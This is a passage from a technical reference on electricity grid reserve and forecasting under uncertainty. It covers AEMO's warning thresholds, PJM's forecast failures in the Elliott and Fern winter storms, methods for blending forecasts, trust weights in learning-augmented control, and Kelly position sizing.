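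But the same limits also slow the response to a real increase in uncertainty. Suppose the invented region has the New South Wales limits, and a sudden change in the weather should raise its FUM from 600 to 900 MW. The FUM takes 14 calculations to exceed the expected reserve of 850 MW. If AEMO recalculates every half-hour, that takes seven hours, so a warning about the evening peak could arrive too late.

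The limits are also weak protection against a FUM that is too low. The minimum is zero, so a broken model that returns zero passes the range check, just as the false forecasts of zero did in August 2025. The limit on falls only slows the drop. In the example, one calculation could take the FUM from 900 to 758 MW, which would be enough to remove the warning. The largest credible loss is the better safeguard because it keeps the threshold at 700 MW or more however low the FUM falls. AEMO can also decide not to issue a warning when the figures are clearly wrong, but someone has to notice the error first, and a missing warning is harder to notice than a strange one.

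Beyond 72 hours, AEMO sets the FUM to zero, even though forecasts that far ahead are still uncertain. A large FUM would probably produce a stream of warnings about shortages that companies still have plenty of time to fix, so AEMO relies on the credible losses alone. The drawback is a sudden change at the 72-hour boundary. If the invented region is forecast to have 850 MW of reserve in four days' time, AEMO issues no warning. A day or so later, a warning can appear even though the forecast has not changed, because the FUM now applies.

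### 95% or 50%?

When AEMO consulted on the new model in early 2024, the electricity retailer Shell Energy, the industry group Clean Energy Council and the Energy Users Association of Australia asked it to lower the confidence level from 95% to 50%. They argued that 95% was too conservative and led to false warnings, which could cause AEMO to pay for emergency reserve. They also pointed out that AEMO's other assessments of future supply use a 50% level, which gives overestimates and underestimates equal weight.

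The consistency argument is weak. A 50% level is sensible for the central forecast of demand, but the FUM is a margin on top of that forecast. If the errors are as often positive as negative, their 50% quantile is zero, so the proposal would in effect abolish the FUM. The next table applies different levels to the invented region.

| Confidence level | FUM | Warning threshold | Warning at 850 MW? |
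|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 MW | 900 MW | Yes |
| 90% | 701 MW | 701 MW | No |
| 80% | 460 MW | 700 MW | No |
| 50% | 0 MW | 700 MW | No |

Any confidence level below about 90% gives the same result as 50%, because the largest credible loss then sets the reserve requirement. The choice in a region like this is therefore between a level above 90% and no FUM at all. Regions with larger forecast errors, or a smaller largest credible loss, have more room for a compromise.

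There is more evidence for the complaint about false warnings. The AEMC's review draws on AEMO's *NEM Lack of Reserve Framework Quarterly Reports*. In the year to June 2025, there were on average 60 forecast notices and 15 actual ones per quarter, compared with 49 and 12 the year before. In both years, there were about four forecasts for every actual shortage.

This ratio overstates the number of mistakes. AEMC credits companies with responding to the forecasts, and a warning that brings another power station into service prevents the shortage it forecast. The FUM also set the threshold for only 22% of the warnings in the year to June 2025, down from 32%. That is between 13 and 17 notices a quarter, depending on whether the share refers to all notices or just the forecasts. Without the FUM, there would still have been at least 43 forecasts for 15 actual shortages.

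It isn't clear why the FUM's share fell, but the AEMC suggests that the new model may be part of the reason. Average demand forecast errors rose in every region and wind forecasts got worse in three of the five, though solar forecasts mostly improved. If the FUM became smaller while the errors in the surplus grew, its coverage would have dropped below 95%. We can't tell from the count of warnings whether that happened. A direct test would be to check how often the error exceeded the FUM, which at 95% coverage should be about 50 times in every 1,000 half-hours.

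Even a perfectly calibrated FUM leaves the question of which level to choose. By the same cost reasoning that gave the 99% quantile in the reserve example, 50% is right only if a megawatt too few costs the same as a megawatt too many, while 95% implies that it costs 19 times as much. The bill from November 2024 gives a rough idea of the real ratio. Pre-activation cost about A$13,800 per MW, and activation about A$15,500 per MWh. Each MWh that replaced a power cut was worth A$49,380, for a net gain of about A$33,900. The longer the shortage, the more often a prepared megawatt earns that gain:

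| Length of the shortage | Chance of shortage at which preparing 1 MW pays off | Equivalent confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 41% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 20% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 10% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 5% | 95% |

The figures suggest that 95% is too cautious for a decision to spend money on a short evening peak, and that 50% is too low for almost anything. But prices from one hot afternoon are weak evidence, and AEMO chose the cheapest reserve it could, so preparing more might have cost more per megawatt. A warning is much cheaper than pre-activation, and costs nothing if companies respond or AEMO decides to wait. So it may make sense to keep a high level for the warning and to require a higher chance of shortage before paying anyone.

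In 2024 AEMO postponed a decision on the 50% proposal. It held that consultation to replace the outside software urgently, so it kept 95% in the meantime and promised to reconsider the level in a wider review of its short-term supply forecasts.

AEMO completed that review's consultation on the warning guidelines on 17 July 2026. The consultation also covered a proposal to apply uncertainty measures to the demand forecasts. AEMO aimed to start running the old and new systems side by side in November 2026, and the new guidelines should take effect on 31 March 2027. AEMO's summary of the consultation doesn't give a confidence level, so it is unclear whether AEMO will keep the 95% level.

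Consumers' representatives were still objecting two months before the consultation ended. In *ST PASA Replacement Project*, a submission from the Justice and Equity Centre, McCloskey (2026) complained that many second-level warnings prove unnecessary and that customers pay for the resulting interventions. McCloskey asked AEMO to correct any systematic bias in its forecasts first and then set the warning parameters as close to "risk-neutral" as possible.

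A risk-neutral operator minimises the average cost, and McCloskey accepts that a power cut and an unnecessary payment are not equally bad. At the November prices, such an operator would prepare for a four-hour shortage that had a 10% chance of happening. The consumer group's position is therefore compatible with a level well above 50%, and is more moderate than the industry's 2024 request.

McCloskey made the same complaint about warnings of too little demand, which AEMO issues when rooftop solar panels leave large power stations with very little to supply. From October 2025 to March 2026, AEMO issued 30 forecast notices and 30 actual ones at the first level, and nine forecast and six actual at the second. The gap between forecast and actual notices is far smaller than for lack of reserve, though equal totals don't prove that each forecast matched an event.

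Real shortages still occur. On 18 December 2025, AEMO signalled that it might need emergency reserve in New South Wales that evening (Lee, 2025, *AEMO signals intention to negotiate RERT contracts as evening supply–demand tightens*). The next day, the state had an actual second-level shortage, with an expected minimum reserve of 664 MW between 16:00 and 17:00 (WattClarity, 2025, *Actual lack of reserve level 2 on Friday 19th December 2025*). At that level, losing the state's largest source of supply would have forced power cuts.

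### Letting a model set the reserve itself

The FUM determines when AEMO issues a warning, and companies or AEMO's staff then decide what to do. A more direct design lets a model set the amount of reserve the operator must hold. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has applied machine learning to its reserve requirements in this way, and Great Britain's Dynamic Reserve Setting project has the same aim.

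The potential gain comes from treating hours differently. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 300 MW in the quietest 80% of hours and 900 MW in the rest. An operator who holds the same reserve all year needs 1,480 MW to keep the overall chance of a shortage at 1%. Nearly all the shortages then come in the volatile hours, when the chance of a shortage is 5%.

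A model that can tell the two kinds of hour apart would set the reserve at 698 MW in quiet hours and 2,094 MW in volatile ones. The average reserve falls 34% to 977 MW, and the chance of a shortage is 1% in every hour.

| Reserve rule | Average reserve | Shortage chance, quiet hours | Shortage chance, volatile hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount all year | 1,480 MW | almost zero | 5% |
| Amount set by a perfect model | 977 MW | 1% | 1% |
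| Model that mistakes one volatile hour in ten for a quiet one | 949 MW | 1% | 3.1% |

The last row shows why the average saving is a poor measure of success. The mistaken model appears to save slightly more than the perfect one because it holds too little reserve in some of the hours that need it most. In those hours, the chance of a shortage is 22%, more than four times the chance with the fixed amount. To judge such a model, an operator should therefore count shortages in the volatile hours separately, and may need several years of data to see enough of them.

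A minimum reserve requirement, such as the largest credible loss in AEMO's rule, reduces the damage from this kind of mistake. With a minimum of 1,000 MW, the chance of a shortage in a misjudged hour falls from 22% to about 13%. The average reserve rises to about 1,200 MW, so the operator gives up nearly half of the saving. Even a generous minimum may not cover a storm that makes demand forecasts and power stations fail together. PJM's extra reserve was not enough in such a storm in December 2022.

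## Why was extra reserve not enough in the December 2022 winter storm?

PJM, the grid operator for 13 US states and Washington, D.C., began 23 December 2022 with almost 29,000 MW more capacity than it expected to need, but by the evening it was short of power. Winter Storm Elliott pushed demand about 9,000 MW above the forecast and disabled far more power stations than PJM had allowed for. The reserve could have covered either problem alone, but the cold caused both.

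### How 29,000 MW disappeared

PJM forecast a peak of 126,968 MW for that Friday and called on more than 155,750 MW, according to *Winter Storm Elliott*, a briefing by PJM's managers (Bryson, Bielak and colleagues, 2023). The actual peak was 136,010 MW, including the demand that customers cut at PJM's request, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). Unplanned outages rose from about 12,000 MW early in the day to about 34,500 MW that night.

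| Friday 23 December | MW |
|---|---|
| Capacity called on | 155,750 |
| Forecast peak | 126,968 |
| Reserve on paper | 28,782 |
| Demand above the forecast | 9,042 |
| Extra outages during the day | 22,500 |
| Shortfall | 2,760 |

This sum is rough because it leaves out exports and is based on the assumption that PJM had already excluded the 12,000 MW of stations that were down at the start.

Conditions worsened on Saturday morning, when outages reached about 46,000 MW, nearly a quarter of PJM's capacity, and demand peaked at 131,113 MW against a forecast of 121,723 MW.

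### The forecast for Saturday morning

*Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023), a talk to a workshop on weather and electricity markets, lists PJM's successive demand forecasts for 08:00 on 24 December.

| Time of forecast | Forecast for 08:00 on 24 December | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 05:45 | 119,745 MW | −8.6% |
| 23 December, 09:45 | 119,798 MW | −8.6% |
| 23 December, 11:45 | 119,837 MW | −8.6% |
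| 23 December, 17:45 | 120,177 MW | −8.3% |
| 23 December, 23:45 | 126,155 MW | −3.7% |
| 24 December, 05:45 | 129,244 MW | −1.4% |

The forecast was about 11,000 MW too low, but it rose by only 432 MW over the first 12 hours. It was still 8.3% too low 15 minutes after PJM declared an emergency on Friday evening. Most of the correction came in the next six hours, too late to start any power station that needed a day's notice.

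Recent forecast errors had misled PJM's forecasters. On Friday morning, demand was running below the forecast. Staff concluded that the holiday was holding it down and would do the same on Saturday, but more likely the cold had not yet reached much of the region. The final forecast for Saturday's peak was about 2,300 MW below the 124,000 MW in Thursday's draft.

### When could operators have known?

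The cold itself was no surprise. Weather forecasts showed it a week ahead, and PJM's forecast team warned the control room about blizzard conditions on 19 December. Sotkiewicz argues that two further clues pointed to high demand:

- On 30 January 2014, in similar temperatures, PJM's demand had peaked at 136,437 MW, almost exactly the level it reached in Elliott.
- On the morning of 22 December, gas for delivery the next day at one eastern trading point cost $59.08, up from $7.63 a day earlier.

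The 2014 record is the better clue because it gives a figure in megawatts. Gas prices show that traders expected trouble but not how much electricity people will use, and the price in Chicago fell that day.

An error monitor would not have helped in time, because demand was below the forecast on Friday morning and a CUSUM would have been accumulating errors in the wrong direction. A check for inputs unlike the training data could have raised an alarm by Thursday, because the forecast temperatures were already outside the range the models were trained on.

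A day's warning would have helped somewhat. On Friday evening, PJM had about 3,000 MW of stations that it could no longer start in time, and another 1,692 MW was out for maintenance that PJM could cancel only with 72 hours' notice. Together, this capacity exceeds the shortfall in the first table, although some of it would probably have failed too.

The outages were much harder to foresee. PJM plans with owners' figures for each station's capabilities and start-up time, so a station's stated availability is also a forecast. Owners gave less than an hour's notice, or none, for 92% of the outages. PJM also expected frozen wells to cut Appalachian gas production by 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, as in earlier cold spells, but the loss was close to 10 billion.

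### Why the training history failed

PJM's demand forecast combines several models, all trained on about three years of data, from mid-2019 to mid-2022. Those years were mild and left out the cold of 2014, so averaging the models gave little protection. According to S&P Global (2023), some areas also cooled by 29°F in 12 hours, breaking PJM's previous record of 22°F.

The holiday made the forecasts worse. Demand usually drops around Christmas, and PJM's forecasts for that period had tended to be too high, so staff had developed corrections that lowered them. Christmas Eve had last fallen on a Saturday in 2016, so the training data included no comparable day. The *lowest* demand on 24 December was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

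Other operators made similar errors. S&P Global reports that peak demand forecasts were about 9% off at the Southwest Power Pool, 8% too low in Texas and 5.5% too low at MISO. MISO found no December day in its records with temperatures close to those expected for 23 December. This suggests that the errors came from a shortage of comparable history rather than a fault specific to PJM's software.

### What a 2% average hides

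PJM's forecasts look good for December 2022 as a whole. *System Operations Report* (Chen, 2023) gives an average error of 2.08% over all hours and 2.20% at daily peaks. Both are within the 3% that S&P Global describes as the usual target for grid operators.

The peak forecasts for 23 and 24 December were too low by 6.6% and 7.2% of actual demand. Alison Silverstein, a consultant and former adviser to regulators, told S&P Global that what matters is "not the mean but the misses". The errors on those two days raised the average for the month only from about 1.9% to about 2.2%, so anyone who judged the forecasts by that average would hardly have noticed the two days on which they mattered most.

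A more useful report would give the largest errors alongside the average, and separate figures for extreme weather. It should also distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low, because only the low ones use up reserve.

### Two failures with one cause

A short calculation shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose extreme cold arrives on one winter day in 100. On that day, there is a 50% chance that demand exceeds the forecast by 9,000 MW and an independent 50% chance that outages exceed the plan by 20,000 MW. Neither happens on other days. Each failure occurs on one winter day in 200.

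A planner who treats the two as independent multiplies their overall rates:

1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000

With 90 days in a winter, that is about once in 440 winters. The true rate is

1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/400

or about once in four or five winters. The first planner would see little reason to pay for more than 20,000 MW of reserve, which covers the larger failure alone. The second would want 29,000 MW.

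PJM actually used a less formal method, allowing for the average outages in past cold spells and then scheduling some extra power stations. But that average included many milder spells, and the most severe cold both makes demand hardest to forecast and breaks the most equipment.

The power station failures were linked. In the two previous winters, PJM's highest outage rates were 7.9% and 7.6%. If 1,400 stations of equal size (roughly the number of units in PJM's fleet) each had an independent 8% chance of failing, more than 10% would fail at once only about one time in 300. During the December 2022 storm, Elliott, the outage rate reached about 24%. Gas-fired stations accounted for around 70% of the lost capacity. They failed mostly because of frozen or broken equipment, though many also ran short of gas.

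### What the operators did

At 17:30 on Friday, PJM ordered stations to run above their normal maximum, which added about 2,300 MW. It also called on *demand response*, customers who have agreed to use less power in an emergency. PJM expected a cut of 4,336 MW and got about 1,100 MW. On Saturday it expected about 7,400 MW and got about 2,400 MW. The expected cuts were also forecasts, made by the companies that manage these customers, and they were much too high. Some customers may already have been using little power because of the holiday.

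PJM also borrowed up to 1,500 MW from its northeastern neighbours and cut exports. Overnight it couldn't spare the power to refill its pumped-storage reservoirs, which left less hydroelectric power for the morning. On Saturday the federal government allowed power stations to exceed their pollution limits.

PJM never had to cut off customers. Its last step before doing so would have been to lower the voltage, which would have reduced demand by about 1.3%, or roughly 1,700 MW. PJM kept that in reserve in case more stations failed. Losing two more generators the size of the 1,035 MW one that failed on Friday evening would have used it up.

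Unlike PJM, its neighbours the Tennessee Valley Authority, Duke Energy's utilities in the Carolinas, and Louisville Gas and Electric with Kentucky Utilities cut customers off. PJM sent them power when it could, but it had little to spare on Saturday morning, when everyone's demand peaked at the same time. Sotkiewicz criticises PJM for continuing to export during its own shortages. PJM replies that stopping every export without guaranteed delivery on Friday evening would still have left it at least 1,789 MW short, and would probably have forced its neighbours to cut off more people.

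### What PJM changed

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) lists the changes made by the following winter. PJM assigned more staff to demand forecasting and set up a process for adjusting forecasts in extreme weather. It also began running a second demand model, borrowed from its long-term planners, which uses a different method and a longer history of data. This is probably the most useful forecasting change, because the second model can draw on older cold spells, and a large difference between the two models' forecasts is a sign that either may be wrong.

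PJM also changed its conditions for holding extra reserve to account for gas pipeline restrictions and the effect of cold on power stations. This addresses the joint failure more directly than a better demand forecast would. At the end of 2023, PJM was still developing a trigger based on how much capacity might fail at extreme temperatures.

### The cold of early 2026

Winter Storm Fern tested these changes in late January 2026. The table draws on PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) and *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor.

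| | Elliott | Fern |
|---|---|---|
| Coldest average temperature across PJM | 4°F | 6°F |
| The same, adjusted for wind | −7°F | 0°F |
| Demand forecast | 9,000 MW too low, a day ahead | At least 7,000 MW too high, five days ahead |
| Total outages | About 46,000 MW | 24,273 MW |
| Outages from fuel problems, at their peak | 9,500 MW | 1,600 MW |
| Outages from equipment problems, at their peak | 28,000 MW | 18,000 MW |
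| Fall in northeastern gas production | 30% | 5% |

The demand forecast for Fern was not clearly better than those for Elliott. On 22 January PJM forecast a record 147,347 MW for the morning of the 27th, but demand never went much above 140,000 MW during the cold spell. The wind-adjusted temperature on the 27th was 6°F warmer than forecast, and many schools and offices had closed. Schools announce closures between 22:00 and 05:00, after PJM's 13:00 deadline for publishing its day-ahead forecast. Forecasting five days ahead is harder than forecasting one day ahead, so the error for Fern isn't strictly comparable with the day-ahead errors for Elliott. But PJM says temperature forecasts for Fern were too cold even a day ahead. In December 2025 they had been too warm, and PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists demand modelling among the challenges of that earlier cold spell.

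The monthly average again did not show the problem. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives an average error of 1.73% for January 2026, lower than in December 2022, the month of Elliott.

Power stations did much better in Fern than in Elliott, with outages about 22,000 MW lower. Romero Luna credits PJM's early scheduling with most of the drop in fuel problems. PJM told gas-fired stations by 09:00 on Friday 23 January whether to run through the following Tuesday morning, so that they could buy gas before the weekend. Fern was also less severe than Elliott once wind is taken into account, and gas producers kept their wells running, so preparation accounts for only part of the improvement.

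In September 2026, the US energy regulator FERC published its nationwide *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period* with the reliability body NERC. FERC says outages were about as large as in January 2025, but performance had improved on earlier storms. It credits early scheduling, better preparation, new cold-weather standards and federal emergency orders, and lists improved demand forecasting as work still to do. Even so, NERC's chief executive, Robb (2026), called Fern a "near-miss". Grid operators did not have to order power cuts, but failures on local networks left about a million people without power.

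Caution was expensive because PJM makes up the difference when a station runs on its orders and market prices don't cover the station's costs. Romero Luna puts these payments at $805 million over ten days, or about $27 for each megawatt-hour of demand. The payments are in dispute. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’* that one utility is trying to recover $145 million and contends that the early scheduling may have broken PJM's rules.

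For the winter of 2026–27, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026) forecasts 182,426 MW of capacity, a peak of about 147,500 MW and exports of 3,200 MW, which leaves about 31,700 MW spare. If the capacity figure doesn't already allow for breakdowns, outages on the scale of Winter Storm Fern's and a demand forecast error like Winter Storm Elliott's would together take about 33,300 MW, slightly more than the spare capacity.

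## How can a system rely less on a forecast without discarding it?

After the 2022 storm, PJM began running a second demand model alongside its main one. When two forecasts disagree, an operator can use a weighted average, which is often more accurate than either. A system can also act on only part of what a forecast implies, with a trust weight setting how much. This weight is hard to set because the best value depends on how large the forecast's errors are now.

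### Blending two forecasts

Suppose an operator has a detailed model whose errors have a standard deviation of 500 MW, and a simple fallback whose errors have one of 1,500 MW. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate blend weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. The model's weight is then

w = fallback variance / (model variance + fallback variance) = 1,500² / (500² + 1,500²) = 0.9

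If the model forecasts 30,000 MW and the fallback forecasts 31,000 MW, the blend is 30,100 MW. The blend's errors have a standard deviation of 474 MW, slightly less than the model's.

Now suppose the model's standard deviation rises to 2,000 MW. Its weight should fall to 0.36.

| Weight on the failed model | Standard deviation of the blend's errors |
|---|---|
| 1 (model only) | 2,000 MW |
| 0.9 (the old weight) | 1,806 MW |
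| 0.36 (the new best weight) | 1,200 MW |
| 0 (fallback only) | 1,500 MW |

The model is now less accurate than the fallback, but it is still worth keeping because blending the two with the right weight makes errors a fifth smaller than using the fallback alone.

That gain depends on the errors being independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the model's best weight after the failure is 0.23, and the blend is only 4% better than the fallback alone.

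The operator also has to estimate the standard deviations from recent errors. If the estimate for the model uses the last 50 errors, it will have risen to only about 1,000 MW ten forecasts after the failure begins, which gives a weight of 0.69. An estimate from the last ten errors would by then use only errors made since the failure began. But an estimate from so few errors is typically off by about 22%, so the weight would fluctuate even when nothing had changed.

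### Reweighting after every outcome

A dozen forecasts have too many variances and correlations to estimate reliably. *Online aggregation* avoids estimating them by setting the weights directly from past performance. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023), a study of French demand during the 2022 energy crisis, describes how this works. Several "experts", which can be statistical models, physical models or people, each give a forecast. The algorithm averages the forecasts using its current weights, then updates the weights once the outcome is known.

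Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, give a simple form of one such algorithm, called MLpol. After each outcome, every forecast earns

credit = 2 × (blend − outcome) × (blend − forecast)

A forecast's credit is positive if moving the blend towards that forecast would have brought the blend closer to the outcome. Each forecast's weight is proportional to its total credit so far, and a forecast with a negative total gets no weight. Suppose three forecasts of 58,000, 59,000 and 63,000 MW start with equal weights, so the blend is 60,000 MW, and demand turns out to be 57,000 MW. Their credits are 12, 6 and −18 million, so the next day's weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

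Such algorithms come with a guarantee about *regret*, the gap between their total loss and that of the best benchmark chosen in hindsight. *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks to Forecast Electricity Consumption* (2024) gives it in rough form:

average error ≲ average error of the best combination + √(number of forecasts / number of days)

The last term also has a constant that depends on how large the errors can get. With 12 forecasts, the square root is 0.46 after 56 days and 0.13 after two years. The guarantee requires the outcomes to stay within some limit, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the data changes.

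Like the long-run coverage of adaptive conformal inference (ACI), this guarantee applies to the average over a whole period, which can include two terrible weeks. It is also relative to the available forecasts, so if they all fail together, the best combination may be nearly as bad.

The same approach works for probabilistic forecasts as well as single-number ones. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) uses it to blend forecasts of price quantiles, then sorts the results so that a higher quantile never falls below a lower one.

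### France in lockdown

France's first pandemic lockdown, in March 2020, was a severe test of reweighting. The main forecasting tool at the electricity company EDF was an additive model, which sums the separate effects of factors such as temperature, time of year and recent demand. Its error is usually around 1%, but in the first weeks of lockdown it was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020), three EDF researchers replayed the period with a blend of up to 12 forecasts. The table gives average percentage errors.

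| Forecast | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Same model, with effects rescaled after each outcome | not used | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard model, every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Blend without the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Blend with the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

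A poor forecast can improve a blend if its error is in the opposite direction from the others. The Saturday forecast was the worst of the 12 in every period, yet adding it reduced the blend's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. It was too low, while the other forecasts were too high because they had been trained on data from when the country was at work. If one forecast is 3,000 MW too high and another is 4,000 MW too low, weights of 4/7 and 3/7 cancel the errors exactly.

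The algorithm adjusted the weights by itself, but the researchers recognised the break and added the Saturday forecast at the start of lockdown, along with others designed for lockdown conditions. One of these used the changes already seen in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. On the first two days, that forecast's typical error was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the standard model. The test also used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which made all the errors smaller than they would have been in practice.

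### Errors that all the forecasts share

A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest forecasts. If every forecast is at least 3,000 MW too high, so is the average, whatever the weights. Wang and colleagues' MELO method addresses this by including corrected forecasts alongside the original ones. Each corrected forecast is a weighted sum of the originals plus a constant. The weights can be negative or add up to more than 1, and the constant can subtract 3,000 MW. MELO fits the weights and constant to past outcomes, giving recent ones more influence.

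It is hard to know in advance how quickly the influence should fade. A correction that consists only of the constant absorbs about half of a sudden shift in two weeks if its memory is 20 days, but only about 1% if its memory is 1,000 days. The longer memory is better in quiet times because it averages out more noise. MELO therefore runs 15 corrections with memories from 20 to 5,000 days, and one with unlimited memory. MLpol then weights all 16 alongside the seven original forecasts.

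Wang and colleagues prove that MELO performs about as well as the best original forecast or the best memory length in the set, whichever is better, apart from an extra error from learning that shrinks over time. The proof assumes that the data and fitted weights stay within limits. They tested MELO on French daily demand from January 2019 to January 2021, with original models trained only on data up to 2018. The table shows root mean squared errors in MW.

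| Method | Before lockdown | During lockdown | After lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed model | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 |
| Reweighting alone | 691 | 2,453 | 907 |
| MELO | 623 | 1,086 | 579 |

Reweighting alone cut the best fixed model's lockdown error by less than a quarter, while MELO cut it by about two-thirds without being given the date of the lockdown. MELO was also slightly more accurate over the whole test than a general-purpose model that received an index of pandemic restrictions. The best single memory length was about 44 days during lockdown and at least 1,000 days before and after it, so no fixed length would have suited all three periods.

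This is strong evidence for one country and one break, though the test again used observed temperatures. An operator would have retrained the original models, which might have narrowed the gap. On two other datasets, where the original forecasts made nearly identical errors, MELO's gain was below 0.5%.

### Acting on part of a forecast

Blending improves the forecast, but a controller's design also has to account for what happens if it acts on a bad one. Researchers measure this by dividing the system's cost by the cost under perfect foresight. *Consistency* is the highest value of this ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and *robustness* is the highest value however wrong the forecast is. The ideal value of both is 1.

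Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, study systems with linear behaviour and squared costs. The next state depends on the current state, the controller's action and an outside disturbance. The controller pays for the square of any deviation from its target and for the square of its action. Their rule is

action = −K × current deviation − λ × (weighted sum of predicted disturbances)

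K and the weights in the sum come from the standard solution to the problem, and λ is the trust weight. With λ = 0, the controller ignores the forecasts and reacts only to what has already happened. With λ = 1, it plans as if every forecast were exact.

One of their examples is a charging station that tries to keep a battery near a target level while cars draw power from it. With their costs, where a squared unit of charging costs a tenth as much as a squared unit of deviation, the rule becomes

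charge = 0.916 × shortfall + λ × 0.916 × (predicted demand now + 0.084 × predicted demand next period + …)

Suppose the battery is 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) below target and one car is forecast to need 5 kWh now. The last two columns show the extra cost compared with knowing whether the car will come.

| Trust weight λ | Charge | Extra cost if the car comes | Extra cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
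| 0 | 1.8 kWh | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 kWh | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 6.4 kWh | 0 | 25 |

Because costs are squared, the extra cost at half trust is a quarter of the worst case, whether or not the forecast is right. If the car comes with probability p, the best λ is p. When p is 80%, the average extra cost is 4 with λ = 0.8, 5 with full trust and 20 with no trust.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a whole sequence of forecasts:

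extra cost ≤ constant × [(1 − λ)² × disturbances + λ² × forecast errors]

Both quantities in the brackets are weighted sums of squares. With λ = 1, perfect forecasts give a ratio of 1, but bad ones can do unlimited damage. Setting λ = 0 limits the damage but gives up the benefit of good forecasts. The bound is smallest at λ = disturbances / (disturbances + forecast errors), which is the blending formula. Ignoring the forecast is equivalent to using a fallback that always predicts no disturbance.

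They also consider a controller that trusts the forecasts completely until their total error passes a threshold, then ignores them. With a tiny threshold, it achieves the best possible consistency and robustness, but it is nearly useless because any real forecast has some error and would soon be ignored. Good consistency and robustness are therefore not enough to make a controller useful.

### Learning the trust weight

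The best λ depends on errors that haven't happened yet, so Li and colleagues estimate it from past ones. At each step, they choose the λ that would have cost least so far. For the battery, ignoring the small effect of later periods, this is

λ = sum of (actual × predicted demand) / sum of (predicted demand)²

If the station predicted 5 kWh four times and the car came three times, λ is 75/100 = 0.75.

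The estimate weights all past forecasts equally, so it responds slowly when forecasts fail after a long good record. If 100 correct forecasts of 5 kWh come before a complete failure, λ takes another 100 forecasts to fall to 0.5. A sudden failure is also likely to weaken the guarantee. Under the guarantee, the cost ratio levels off as forecast errors grow, but there is a penalty that increases with variation in the disturbances and the forecasts.

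In simulations of a robot following a path and of the charging station, the rule performed about as well as the best fixed λ at each level of forecast error. The station's tests included one day of real charging records. The rule also did well at balancing a pole on a moving cart, a nonlinear problem. But the level of forecast error stayed the same throughout each run, so these tests don't show how λ responds when good forecasts fail.

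Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, a follow-up by the first author of the 2021 paper, uses a rule that forgets:

new λ = λ from k steps ago − β × (how fast the error from k steps ago rises with λ)

The result stays between 0 and 1. k is the number of steps each forecast covers, and β sets the size of the adjustment. The delay is necessary because the controller can't score a five-step forecast until all five outcomes are known.

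The lag has two parts: the wait for a failed forecast's complete score, and the gradual fall in λ after that. Suppose k is 5, λ starts at 1, and each update after a failure lowers it by 0.25. For the first five steps, λ stays at 1 because no failed forecast has a complete score yet. Each later value is calculated from the one five steps before, so λ is 0.75 for the next five steps, 0.5 for the five after that and 0.25 for another five, reaching zero at step 21. Australia's faulty forecasts in August 2025 lasted six dispatch intervals, so a trust weight with this delay would have started to fall only in the last one. A larger β makes λ fall faster after the wait, but also makes it react more to ordinary errors.

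The newer guarantee covers nonlinear systems and has no penalty for variation. It bounds how much worse the controller performs, on average over T steps, than it would with the best fixed λ. This bound shrinks roughly as √(k/T), where k is the number of steps the forecasts cover, so doubling k doubles the time needed to reach the same bound. The proof assumes that the controller eventually receives the true disturbance values, which a frozen meter would prevent, and that it can always keep the system within safe limits.

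*Learning-Augmented Control* does test a failure partway through a run, again in simulation. A robot followed a path for 200 steps. Its forecasts were perfect in the first and last thirds, but in the middle third two out of every five had large errors. A controller that relied fully on the forecasts became unstable. The controller that learned λ lowered it almost to zero and had the lowest total cost of the four tested, including one that always ignored the forecasts. The test may have been easier than it looks, because the errors repeated every five steps and the delay was also five steps, so the updates for corrupted steps were always based on corrupted forecasts. An irregular fault would probably be harder to track.

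### Sizing a trade under doubt

A trader can apply a trust weight by taking a smaller position. If an asset has expected return μ and variance σ², and the trader holds f times their capital in it, the capital grows at a rate of about

growth = μf − σ²f²/2

Growth is largest at f = μ/σ², known as the Kelly position. A position c times as large gives a fraction 2c − c² of the maximum growth.

| Position, as a multiple of Kelly | Share of maximum growth |
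|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | −300% |

A trader who overestimates the expected return by a factor of two holds twice the Kelly position and has no growth. Halving the position gives up a quarter of the growth if the forecast is right, but results in the correct size if the forecast is twice too high. Underestimating the standard deviation by a factor of two is worse, because the position is then four times too large and the capital shrinks at eight times the maximum growth rate.

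The textbook rule from the start of this reference already includes some of this caution. With γ = 5, its position is half the capital, which is only a fifth of the Kelly position. If the standard deviation doubles, that position is 0.8 of the new Kelly position and still achieves 96% of the growth then available, though with much more risk than the trader wanted.

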